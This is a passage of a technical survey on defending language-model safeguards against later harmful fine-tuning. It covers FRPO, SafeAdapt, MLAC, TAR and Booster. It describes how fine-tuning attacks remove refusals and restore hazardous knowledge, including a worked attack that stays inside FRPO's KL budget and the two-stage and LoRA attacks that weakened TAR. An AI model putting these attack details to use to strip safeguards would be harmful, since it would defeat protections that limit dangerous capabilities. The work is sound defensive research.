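Some protection carried over to unforeseen attacks, where even the worst of the trained models did twice as well as the undefended one. But between sizes 4 and 16, the score against the training attack rose by 17 points while the score against unforeseen attacks fell by almost 5, so a developer who looked only at the first would have chosen one of the less robust models.

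Adding a second attack to training barely raised the average on unforeseen attacks. Training against $\ell_2$ alone reached 50.7, and training against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ together reached 50.9 with twice the computation. A method that uses no attacks, and only mixes random alterations of the training images, raised an ordinary network's average from 13.2 to 23.2. This is far below 50.7, but the method did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

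Protection against one attack can also conflict with protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple task in which a classifier must predict a label $y$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. The input has one strong feature, which usually equals $y$, and many weak ones, which are random numbers that lean slightly toward $y$. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with mean $0.02y$ and standard deviation 1. Their sum averages $200y$ with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. When $y = +1$, an $\ell_\infty$ attack that moves every feature by 0.04 can shift the average sum from 200 to −200 but barely changes the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attack with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$ but can only lower the average sum from 200 to 198. A classifier that resists one attack must therefore rely on features that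 the other can reverse. By their theorem, no classifier can get its average error over these two attacks below one half, the error rate of always predicting $+1$.

The conflict between resisting different attacks is smaller on real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, a model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ for each image. A model trained on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image kept 61.1%. Based on the best specialized models, accuracy would be 66.2% if there were no conflict, so the conflict lowered it by about 5 points. Safeguards could face similar conflicts if resisting one sort of fine-tuning requires relying on features that another sort erases.

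### When two proxies cover a third attack

In one case, researchers can explain why a small proxy set was enough. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) wanted classifiers that resist $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but trained only against the two extremes, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. In two dimensions, the $\ell_1$ ball is a diamond and the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii (12 for $\ell_1$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$), the largest $\ell_2$ ball that fits inside the union of the two shapes has a radius of 0.22. The standard $\ell_2$ attack has a radius of 0.5, so most of it lies outside anything the model trained on. But the convex hull of the two shapes, which also includes every weighted average of their points, contains an $\ell_2$ ball of radius about 0.6, which is large enough to cover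 the standard attack.

For a linear classifier, resistance to both extremes guarantees resistance over the whole hull. Such a classifier's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$, where $w$ is its vector of weights. If $\delta=t\delta_1+(1-t)\delta_2$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, the change in score is

$$w\cdot\delta=t\,(w\cdot\delta_1)+(1-t)\,(w\cdot\delta_2),$$

which cannot be worse than the worse of the two original changes. Two proxies are therefore enough when the third attack is a blend of them and the model responds to a blend with roughly the same blend of its responses.

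Deep networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested whether the argument still holds. They varied the two training radii so that the hull always contained the same $\ell_2$ ball, while the radius of the largest $\ell_2$ ball inside the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. Measured $\ell_2$ robustness hardly changed, as the hull argument predicts. In their main comparison, the model trained on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ had 66.4% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks, which were not used in its training, against 68.7% for a model trained on $\ell_2$. Much of this robustness came from $\ell_1$ training, which gave 64.9% on its own. Adding $\ell_\infty$ mattered more when the attacker could pick any of the three norms, where accuracy was 42.4% with both and 22.1% with $\ell_1$ alone.

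The argument fails for attacks that are not blends in this sense. Tramèr and Boneh combined pixel noise with small rotations and shifts of the image, using part of the budget for each. A model trained on whichever of the two was worse kept 65.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. For $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Rotating an image half as far does not change each pixel half as much, so rotations lack the geometry that the two-proxy argument depends on.

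Training on the extremes helped somewhat even against quite different attacks. Croce and Hein tested eight such attacks, including stickers, frames, fog and JPEG changes. When the attacker could choose the worst of the eight for each image, the model trained on both extremes kept 15.9% accuracy, compared with at most 8.6% for models trained on one norm. But training on extremes does not always help. Kang and colleagues got worse results on their unforeseen attacks when they trained on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ together than when they trained on $\ell_1$ alone.

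There is little reason to expect fine-tuning to be linear, since the order of training steps matters and a new random seed can shift the outcome by many points. A developer can test for linearity by training on a mixture of the datasets from two proxy runs. The damage should fall between that of the two original runs. If it exceeds both, passing both proxies is weak evidence about the runs between them.

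### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask how much worse a classifier can do when the real attacker has a larger set of changes than the one used in training. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ be the changed versions of image $x$ that appear in training and $\mathcal{U}(x)$ the larger set that the attacker can use. The classifier first turns an image into a list of features $h(x)$ and then labels it from those. The variation of the features over a set $\mathcal{N}$ is

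$$V(h,\mathcal{N})=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in \mathcal{N}(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big],$$

or how far apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same image. If $L_{\mathcal{N}}$ is the expected worst-case loss over $\mathcal{N}$, the bound is

$$L_{\mathcal{U}}-L_{\mathcal{P}}\le c\,V(h,\mathcal{U}),$$

where the constant $c$ depends on how fast the final labeling step and the loss can change. A model whose features barely move under the new attack cannot do much worse against it.

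The developer cannot measure variation over the unknown set $\mathcal{U}$, so Dai and colleagues look for a way to bound it using variation over the training set $\mathcal{P}$. They define an expansion function $s$ that goes to zero as its input does and satisfies $V(h,\mathcal{U})\le s(V(h,\mathcal{P}))$ for every feature extractor $h$ the developer might train. If one exists, reducing variation on the training attacks also limits it on the unforeseen ones. They prove that one exists when both sets are $\ell_p$ balls and the features are linear and do not respond vastly more to some directions of change than to others. In general, none exists when the training set contains only the unaltered image, because variation on that set is always zero, whatever the model would do under attack.

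This suggests adding a penalty on variation to ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks in training, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of several unseen attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%. Accuracy under the training attack stayed about the same, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. According to the paper, the bound can be loose, and nobody has shown when an expansion function exists for neural networks. Across 315 saved versions of one network, variation on the larger set stayed below a linear function, with a modest slope, of variation on the smaller set, but that test used only $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls.

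For fine-tuning, the analogous step would be to penalize differences in the model's behavior across proxy runs. This could help only if the proxies change the same internal features that future training will change. If refusals depend on a feature that no proxy changes, the developer can reduce the measured variation to zero without learning anything about that feature.

### Regret and unsolvable environments

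A pure worst-case search can get stuck on hopeless cases, as the active sampler did in Lunar Lander. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find a goal in a maze while a second network placed the walls. If that network is rewarded for the agent's failure, it can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing.

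Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), instead rewards the designer for regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible result in that environment. PAIRED estimates regret with a second agent, the antagonist:

1. The designer builds an environment.
2. The agent in training, called the protagonist, and the antagonist both attempt it several times.
3. Regret is the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
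4. The designer and the antagonist train to increase regret, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

If the goal is unreachable, both agents and the designer get zero reward. The designer gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, so the mazes have to become harder as the protagonist improves.

The same idea applies to later training. Suppose a safeguard refuses 95% of harmful requests after run A, 60% after run B and none after run C, while the best achievable figures are 97%, 92% and 0%. A pure worst-case search selects C, where no way of training the safeguard can help. Regret, the gap between the best achievable figure and the actual one, is 2, 32 and 0 points, so a regret search selects B.

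Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents in human-designed mazes. PAIRED agents solved 40% of attempts in one maze and 18% in another. Agents trained against a pure worst-case designer solved 10% in the first and none in the second, and agents trained on random layouts never solved either. Dennis and colleagues also proved that the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret if all three networks reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible to the protagonist. Training may never reach such an equilibrium.

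Minimizing worst-case regret can also help when important environments are rare. In one experiment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze, so it may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand and rewards lie between 0 and 1, going to the corner lowers average reward by at most 0.001, which ordinary training may never correct. Regret is high in those rare mazes, because another policy would have found the cheese. The paper proves that if a policy can see the whole maze and is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any mix of mazes from the defined set.

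In the experiments, random sampling taught the right goal in this task only when about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and the strongest succeeded with one maze in 100,000. The strongest method used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which a developer would not usually have. In a harder task with keys and chests, a method that estimated the best reward from past attempts did worse than random sampling, because those attempts rarely produced a good result in the mazes that mattered.

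These methods can use only environments that they can generate. When every training maze had the cheese in the corner, regret-based training helped only if the designer could edit mazes to move the cheese. For fine-tuning, a developer would also need a reference safeguard good enough to show what is achievable in each run, and training one could take as many resources as training the original.

### Drawing the set around the model

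Another approach is to avoid listing training runs at all. Whatever data and method somebody uses, the result is another model at some distance from the original. In February 2026, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, proposed training a model so that all nearby models behave well too. They measure distance with the KL divergence. If the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and the fine-tuned one with probability $Q(y\mid x)$, then

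$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), maximizes the lowest reward that any model within radius $\rho$ could have:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\rho.$$

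The full objective also penalizes distance from the model before safety training. The reward $r$ could be a safety score, for example.

The inner minimum has an exact solution, so FRPO needs no simulated fine-tuning. The first step replaces the limit on distance with a price $\lambda$ per unit of KL. For a fixed price, the worst model multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

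$$Q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y')/\lambda}\big]}$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, an answer with reward 0 gains a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148, over one with reward 1. Putting $Q^*$ back into the problem gives the dual, in which only the price remains to be chosen:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}$$

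The first term, called the entropic risk, resembles an average reward but gives extra weight to bad answers, especially when $\lambda$ is small. In practice, Sabbaghi and colleagues fix $\lambda$ in advance and train the model to maximize this term. They build on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those with above-average reward. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, FRPO becomes GRPO.

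For large $\lambda$, the entropic risk is approximately the mean reward minus $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\lambda)$. The best price is then $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and the whole expression becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}.$$

With a radius of $\rho=0.1$, $\sqrt{2\rho}\approx0.447$. A model with a mean safety reward of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.30 then scores $0.90-0.447\times0.30\approx0.77$. A second model with a lower mean, 0.86, but a standard deviation of only 0.10 scores $0.86-0.447\times0.10\approx0.82$. The first model ranks higher under ordinary training and the second under FRPO. The two tie at $\rho=0.02$, so the first is still the better choice if later training will change the model very little.

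The approximation slightly overestimates the first model's worst-case reward. If the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and the model answers every prompt safely 90% of the time, the exact worst case at this radius is about 0.74.

### What the FRPO experiments found

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, once with FRPO and once with GRPO. They then fine-tuned the models on benign data and measured how often they still refused harmful requests. With $\lambda=0.2$, the FRPO models refused more of these requests than the GRPO models after training on Alpaca and on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The advantage on GSM8K was larger for Mistral, whose refusal rate still fell with FRPO, but more slowly. After GSM8K training, the FRPO version of Mistral solved 56.2% of the test problems and the GRPO version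 55.5%, so FRPO's advantage did not come from learning less from the new data.

The method also protected a skill unrelated to safety. The researchers trained a model on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on code. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with GRPO but only to 64.5% with FRPO at $\lambda=2$, and the coding scores were almost the same. The rule $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}$ had predicted a $\lambda$ about ten times larger than in the safety experiments, because rewards varied about ten times as much.

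The FRPO paper bases its choice of radius on fine-tuning Mistral in 48 settings, which varied the dataset, learning rate, number of passes and choice between LoRA and full training. Most runs ended with a KL divergence between 0.02 and 0.3 per token (a word or piece of a word). Beyond about 0.3, the model's helpfulness collapsed. The paper therefore treats 0.3 as the limit for later training, on the assumption that a customer would not keep a model that had moved further. FRPO did better than GRPO across this range.

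Other methods define the ball over weights or activations. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights where a small step in any direction raises the loss only slightly. Adding SAM to GRPO preserved more safety than GRPO alone during GSM8K training, but less than FRPO. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations, on the theory that fine-tuning does its damage by shifting them. Each distance misses some changes that matter. For example, when Rosati and colleagues rescaled attention weights, the change sped up a later attack even though its KL distance was zero.

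### Does later training stay in the ball?

For ordinary customers, the 48 settings are fair evidence that a useful fine-tuned model usually stays within 0.3 per token. But they cover only one model and two datasets, and a customer who cares about a single narrow task might accept a loss of general helpfulness. It is more doubtful that the limit holds over several rounds of training, because each round can stay close to the model it started from while the final model ends up far from the original.

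The units also don't match, because the derivation measures KL over whole answers, while the experiments measure it per token and put that figure into the formula for $\lambda$. A 100-token answer at 0.3 per token has a total KL of 30. With the standard deviation of about 0.07 in the safety experiments, the approximate formula would give $\lambda\approx0.009$, less than a twentieth of the value that worked. The formula seems useful for choosing $\lambda$, but the experiments do not show that FRPO keeps even the worst model within 0.3 per token safe.

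A simple attack shows how bad that model could be. Suppose a safeguarded model complies with a harmful request once in a million attempts, and an attacker makes it comply every time, with the same answers it would have given on those rare occasions. The KL is $\ln(10^6)\approx13.8$, or about 0.07 per token for a 200-token answer. This is well inside the budget, so the attack is in the set. But training is unlikely to find it, because FRPO estimates the entropic risk from typically 4 to 16 sampled answers per prompt, which would almost never include a compliant one.

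The constraint is also an average over prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose this so that a customer's training can change the model a lot on the customer's own task as long as it changes little elsewhere. An attacker can concentrate changes in the same way. If 1% of prompts are harmful and the model stays the same on all others, an average of 0.3 allows a KL of 30 on the harmful ones. The theory accounts for this because the worst-case model in the derivation can also concentrate its changes, but it covers only the prompts in safety training, in the proportions they have there. A developer who checks whether a fine-tuned model has stayed in the ball should therefore measure KL separately on harmful requests. The main safety experiments used benign fine-tuning data, so they don't show how well FRPO would hold up if someone trained the model on harmful answers.

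### Restricting the later updates

FRPO changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model stays safe under more later trainings $T$. The alternative is to change $T$. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, April 2026) describes a method that proves a policy safe throughout a region of weight space and keeps all later training inside that region.

SafeAdapt starts from a policy that is already safe on its first task and a function that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. It lists every state in which some action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there. It then computes a box around the current weights,

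$$\theta-a\le\theta'\le\theta+a,$$

where $a$ gives each weight its own permitted change. Interval bound propagation, a technique that pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer, proves that every policy in the box prefers a safe action in every listed state. After each later update, SafeAdapt clips any weight that has left the box back to the boundary. The guarantee therefore holds for any data, reward, learning rate or number of steps.

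The SafeAdapt experiments used small grid worlds, including Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross ice without falling into holes. SafeAdapt kept the agent safe on the first task while it adapted to a second. With elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalizes changes to important weights but doesn't prevent them, the agent sometimes lost its safe behavior because a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

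The proof covers only the listed states of the first task, and only a policy that always takes its most probable action. A language model can receive an unlimited number of prompts, its answers are usually sampled at random, and nobody has a function that labels every possible answer correctly. The computed ranges also become looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box and leaves less room to learn.

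Even if researchers overcame these limits, the method would work only where the developer controls the optimizer, as in its own later training or a fine-tuning service it hosts. Anyone who downloads open weights can skip the clipping step.

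## Simulating fine-tuning attacks during safety training

FRPO and SafeAdapt protect a region around the model without simulating any later training. A more direct approach attacks copies of the model during safety training, by fine-tuning them on harmful data for a few steps, and adjusts the original until the attacked copies stay safe. The developer has to choose the attacks, which serve as a proxy set for the unknown future training.

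The best-known method of this kind is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues presented in 2024 as the first method to give language models strong resistance to hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues soon overturned its main results by changing details of the attack such as the random seed. But TAR's ablations, which removed or varied one part of the method at a time, are still good evidence on how to choose simulated attacks.

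### MLAC, the forerunner

The idea goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a model that stays useful for one task but gives an attacker who fine-tunes it for another task no advantage over starting from random weights. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps, passing through weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$. The outer loop then changes the original weights to raise the harmful-task loss along that path while lowering the loss on the desired task:

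$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell_{\text{desired}}(\theta)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k)\Big)$$

The outer loop also adjusts the simulated attacker's output layer and learning rate to make the attack more effective, so the defender isn't trained against a badly tuned attack.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies in which they replaced all pronouns with "they". The desired task was to recognize a person's profession, and the blocked task was to recognize their gender. Each test attacker could try 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers, but did only about as well at recognizing gender as if it had started from a random network. An older method, which removes gender information from the model's internal features without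 simulating any fine-tuning, did not hinder the attackers.

Training with sixteen inner steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps, but this result comes from one yes-or-no task on one tiny model. The paper leaves stronger attackers for future work, including those who train small added modules instead of the whole model. TAR later had trouble with this kind of attack.

### TAR step by step

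TAR applies the two loops to a modern chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The version for biosecurity uses two kinds of text: hazardous data, meaning biology text that stands in for dangerous knowledge, and retain data, on which the model should stay as good as before. Training goes as follows:

1. Install an ordinary safeguard. TAR assigns every token a fixed random vector and trains the model until its internal states on hazardous text point along those vectors. Training on retain data at the same time preserves other abilities. The resulting weights are $\theta_0$.
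2. Draw one attack from the list of simulated attacks, and copy the current model.
3. Fine-tune the copy for 64 steps as the attack prescribes, which gives the attacked weights $\theta'$.
4. Compute the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$ on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on, and take its gradient $g_{\text{TR}}$.
5. Compute the retain loss on the model before the attack, and take its gradient $g_{\text{retain}}$. This loss is
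$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2,$$
where the first term is the usual prediction loss on retain text $x$ and the second penalizes any drift of the internal states $h$ from those of the model in step 1.
6. Discard the attacked copy, and update the original weights with both gradients:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,g_{\text{TR}}+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,g_{\text{retain}})$$
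7. Return to step 2, for 750 rounds in total.

Step 4 involves a shortcut. The loss at $\theta'$ depends on the original weights $\theta$ only through 64 optimizer steps, and an exact gradient would have to pass back through all of them. For an attack of one plain gradient step, $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell(\theta)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')=(I-\alpha H)\,\nabla_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta'),$$

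where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss. Sixty-four steps would produce a product of 64 such factors. TAR replaces the whole product with the identity matrix. It takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as though the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight. This first-order approximation is common in meta-learning (training a model for how it will behave after further training), and it makes the method affordable with billions of weights. But it ignores how a change in the original weights would alter the course of the attack.

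### Why maximizing entropy worked better

Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious choice for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, as in MLAC, and ran into two problems. The attacker's loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token, and it has no upper limit, so training can diverge. When they capped the loss, the model learned to make it explode during the first steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker recovered soon after.

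They got better results by maximizing the entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

$$\mathcal{H}(p)=-\sum_{v} p_v\log p_v ,$$

where $v$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is largest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is $\log 128{,}256\approx 11.76$. At that point the attacker's loss is also 11.76 on every token, whatever the correct answer is.

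A model can have a high loss in other ways, such as by being confidently wrong, which may be easier to undo. Henderson and colleagues had encountered an extreme case, in which a classifier trained to have a high loss on a yes-or-no task can swap the two labels. The attacker then only needs to swap them back, so they added a correction to prevent this. A uniform prediction avoids the problem because it contains no answer to recover. With entropy as the objective, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high at every step of the simulated attacks. In one test attack on the finished model, predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps, three times as long as the attacks in training.

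### One run as many attacks

An attacker may stop after 10 steps or after 60, and simulating a separate attack of each length would take a lot of compute. But a 64-step run passes through the end points of all the shorter runs with the same data and settings. TAR therefore computes the tamper-resistance loss at several points along one run, for example at every fourth step, and adds up the gradients. One 64-step run then covers 16 attacks, of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps, which would take 544 steps if run separately.

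The 16 attacks share their data, learning rate and optimizer, so the trick varies only the length of training, though it does so with little compute. It also requires a learning rate that doesn't depend on the planned length. Many real runs lower the rate gradually over their planned length, so the first 20 steps of a long run differ from a complete 20-step run.

Even with this saving, 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 steps of simulated attack, enough for an attacker to run 96 attacks of 500 steps each.

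### Which attacks TAR simulated

The biosecurity model was trained against six attacks, which combined three data recipes with two learning rates, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$. Two recipes used hazardous text from different sources. The third was a two-stage attack that began with retain data and switched to hazardous text at a random point, on average two thirds of the way through. All six attacks updated every weight and ran for 64 steps with the same optimizer and batch size.

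The test set had 26 attacks of 500 steps each. It added three other optimizers, a learning rate ten times lower, gradual warmup and periodic restarts of the learning rate, two other batch sizes, a hazardous dataset not used in training, and LoRA. After these attacks, the TAR model answered 35.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly on average, compared with 25% for guessing and 70.5% for the unprotected model. The 35.2% figure is from after Tamirisa and colleagues corrected an error in the order of their test data. The best of four simpler unlearning methods scored 61.3%, and a version of MLAC adapted to the same model scored 50.6%.

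The two-stage attack was a late addition, because it had broken earlier versions of the safeguard. It's the most instructive part of the paper for anyone choosing proxies:

| Simulated attacks in training | Accuracy after all 26 test attacks | Accuracy after the two-stage test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two-stage attack | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| With the two-stage attack | 35.2% | 29.7% |

Only two of the 26 test attacks were two-stage attacks. If all 26 count equally, those two account for about 2.2 points of the 9.7-point improvement in the average, and the other 24 must have improved by an average of about 8 points. So one well-chosen proxy helped against many attacks that it did not closely resemble. This is probably because the first stage moves the model away from its released weights before it trains on the hazardous data, so the safeguard has to work from more than one starting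 point.

The simulated attacks may have matched the test attacks even less closely. The paper describes the test attacks as having the stages in the opposite order, with hazardous text for the first 40% of the steps and retain data for the rest. If that description is accurate, training against one order also protected against the other.

The researchers found an attack that worked, trained against it, and then tested on the same type, so the 29.7% is still not a held-out result. They acknowledge that the test set grew this way as they discovered attacks that broke intermediate versions.

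### How far the protection reached

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps with a hazardous dataset absent from training. In every version, the attacker's loss plateaued and then dropped. The plateau was higher and lasted longer when the simulated attacks were longer, so a developer can use more computing time in training to make a model resist longer attacks. Training on 64-step attacks gave protection that mostly held for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long. Beyond that, the outcome varied with the order of the attacker's data.

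TAR's protection was less reliable when other aspects of the attack changed. Its resistance to LoRA attacks was uneven, and some attacks with learning rates outside the training range also succeeded. The LoRA attacks in the test set used a hazardous dataset, learning rates, an optimizer and a batch size that all appeared in training, so they differed from a simulated attack only in being longer and in which weights they changed. Full fine-tuning can produce any weights that LoRA can, so by that measure LoRA is the weaker attack. A developer therefore can't assume that training against a less constrained attack protects against every more constrained one. When the optimizer can train only small added matrices, it may take a different path from the ones TAR was trained to resist.

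Tamirisa and colleagues expect that adding such attacks to the training list would fix the problem, as it did for the two-stage attack. That seems plausible for any single weakness, but each fix takes another round of training and covers only a known attack.

### What TAR cost

The models lost general ability, which the researchers measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, leaving out those close to the hazardous domain. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7% for the biosecurity model, from 68.2% to 56.5% for the chemical security model, and from 68.2% to 60.7% for the cybersecurity model.

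The ablations for biosecurity show where the loss came from:

| Version | General accuracy | Hazardous accuracy before attack | Hazardous accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard alone lowered general accuracy by 7.6 points and gave little protection against fine-tuning. Simulated attacks alone gave nearly all of the protection, but the resulting model showed more hazardous knowledge before an attack than after one. This happens because the tamper-resistance loss applies only to attacked copies of the model, and no other term in the loss makes the released model safe. A developer who simulates later training therefore also has to include the case where no later training happens.

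The weight on the tamper-resistance loss, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, controls the tradeoff between safety and general ability. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy on hazardous topics after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered general accuracy from 62.5% to 54.7%.

TAR may harm customers in another way. When an attack on a TAR model failed to restore hazardous knowledge, it usually left general accuracy low too. The developer need not mind if an attacker's model breaks, but a biology company whose data happen to contain similar text could break its own. Clean data did not cause this problem in a small test, where fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and its accuracy on hazardous questions only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

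TAR did much less for refusals. For these, the tamper-resistance loss rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer, because a model that gives every token the same probability cannot refuse. The researchers fine-tuned the finished model on 541 examples of harmful compliance and then tried a standard set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model without TAR. Before any fine-tuning, they succeeded 31.4% of the time with TAR and 14.7% without it, so TAR had made the released model easier to jailbreak.

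### Booster and the single simulated step

A month after TAR came a much cheaper relative. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalize the progress that the attacker makes with it:

$$\min_\theta\ f(\theta)+\lambda\left[h(\theta)-h\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the loss on refusals, $h$ is the loss on harmful answers, and $\alpha$ is the length of the simulated step. For a short step, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert$. Booster therefore favors weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so that an attacker's first steps achieve little. TAR requires a bad outcome for the attacker at the end of the simulated run, while Booster only requires the attacker's progress to be slow. Huang and colleagues had first tried to raise the harmful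 loss after the step, as in MLAC, but training became unstable and the model ended up repeating a single word.

Booster is meant for a fine-tuning service whose customers slip some harmful examples into ordinary data. In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, for about 2,000 steps. Afterwards, a classifier rated 8.3% of the Booster model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 33.7% for ordinary safety training. With 2,500 examples, the figures were 50.9% and 75.3%. Booster's safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, mainly because each update needs three gradients instead of one.

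One simulated step thus gave some protection over thousands of real ones, but the result depended heavily on the choice of step. The share of unsafe answers was 4.7% with $\alpha=0.01$ and 72.4% with $\alpha=0.5$, compared with 31.8% without any simulated step. The simulation also needed a minimum amount of harmful data. The share was 54.0% with twenty examples and 5.1% with fifty. The later attack drew on the same collection of harmful questions as the simulation, so fifty examples may not be enough against an attack that uses a different collection.

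Booster's protection depended on the harmful examples being mixed with harmless ones. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-9B on 500 examples that were all harmful. Afterwards, 66.9% of the model's responses were unsafe with Booster and 65.5% without it. A developer who had tested only mixed datasets would have missed this.

Researchers are still building on the single-step simulation. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Booster with Vaccine, an earlier method that trains refusals while shifting the model's internal activations in the most damaging direction. The paper argues that these shifts cover the region a later harmful step could reach, but an attack has many steps. Huang and colleagues had tried a similar combination. Compared with Booster alone, it cut the share of unsafe responses from 12.2% to 6.0% after fine-tuning on 500 examples, but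 only from 71.8% to 68.7% after 2,500.

### Letting the attack succeed and ruin the model

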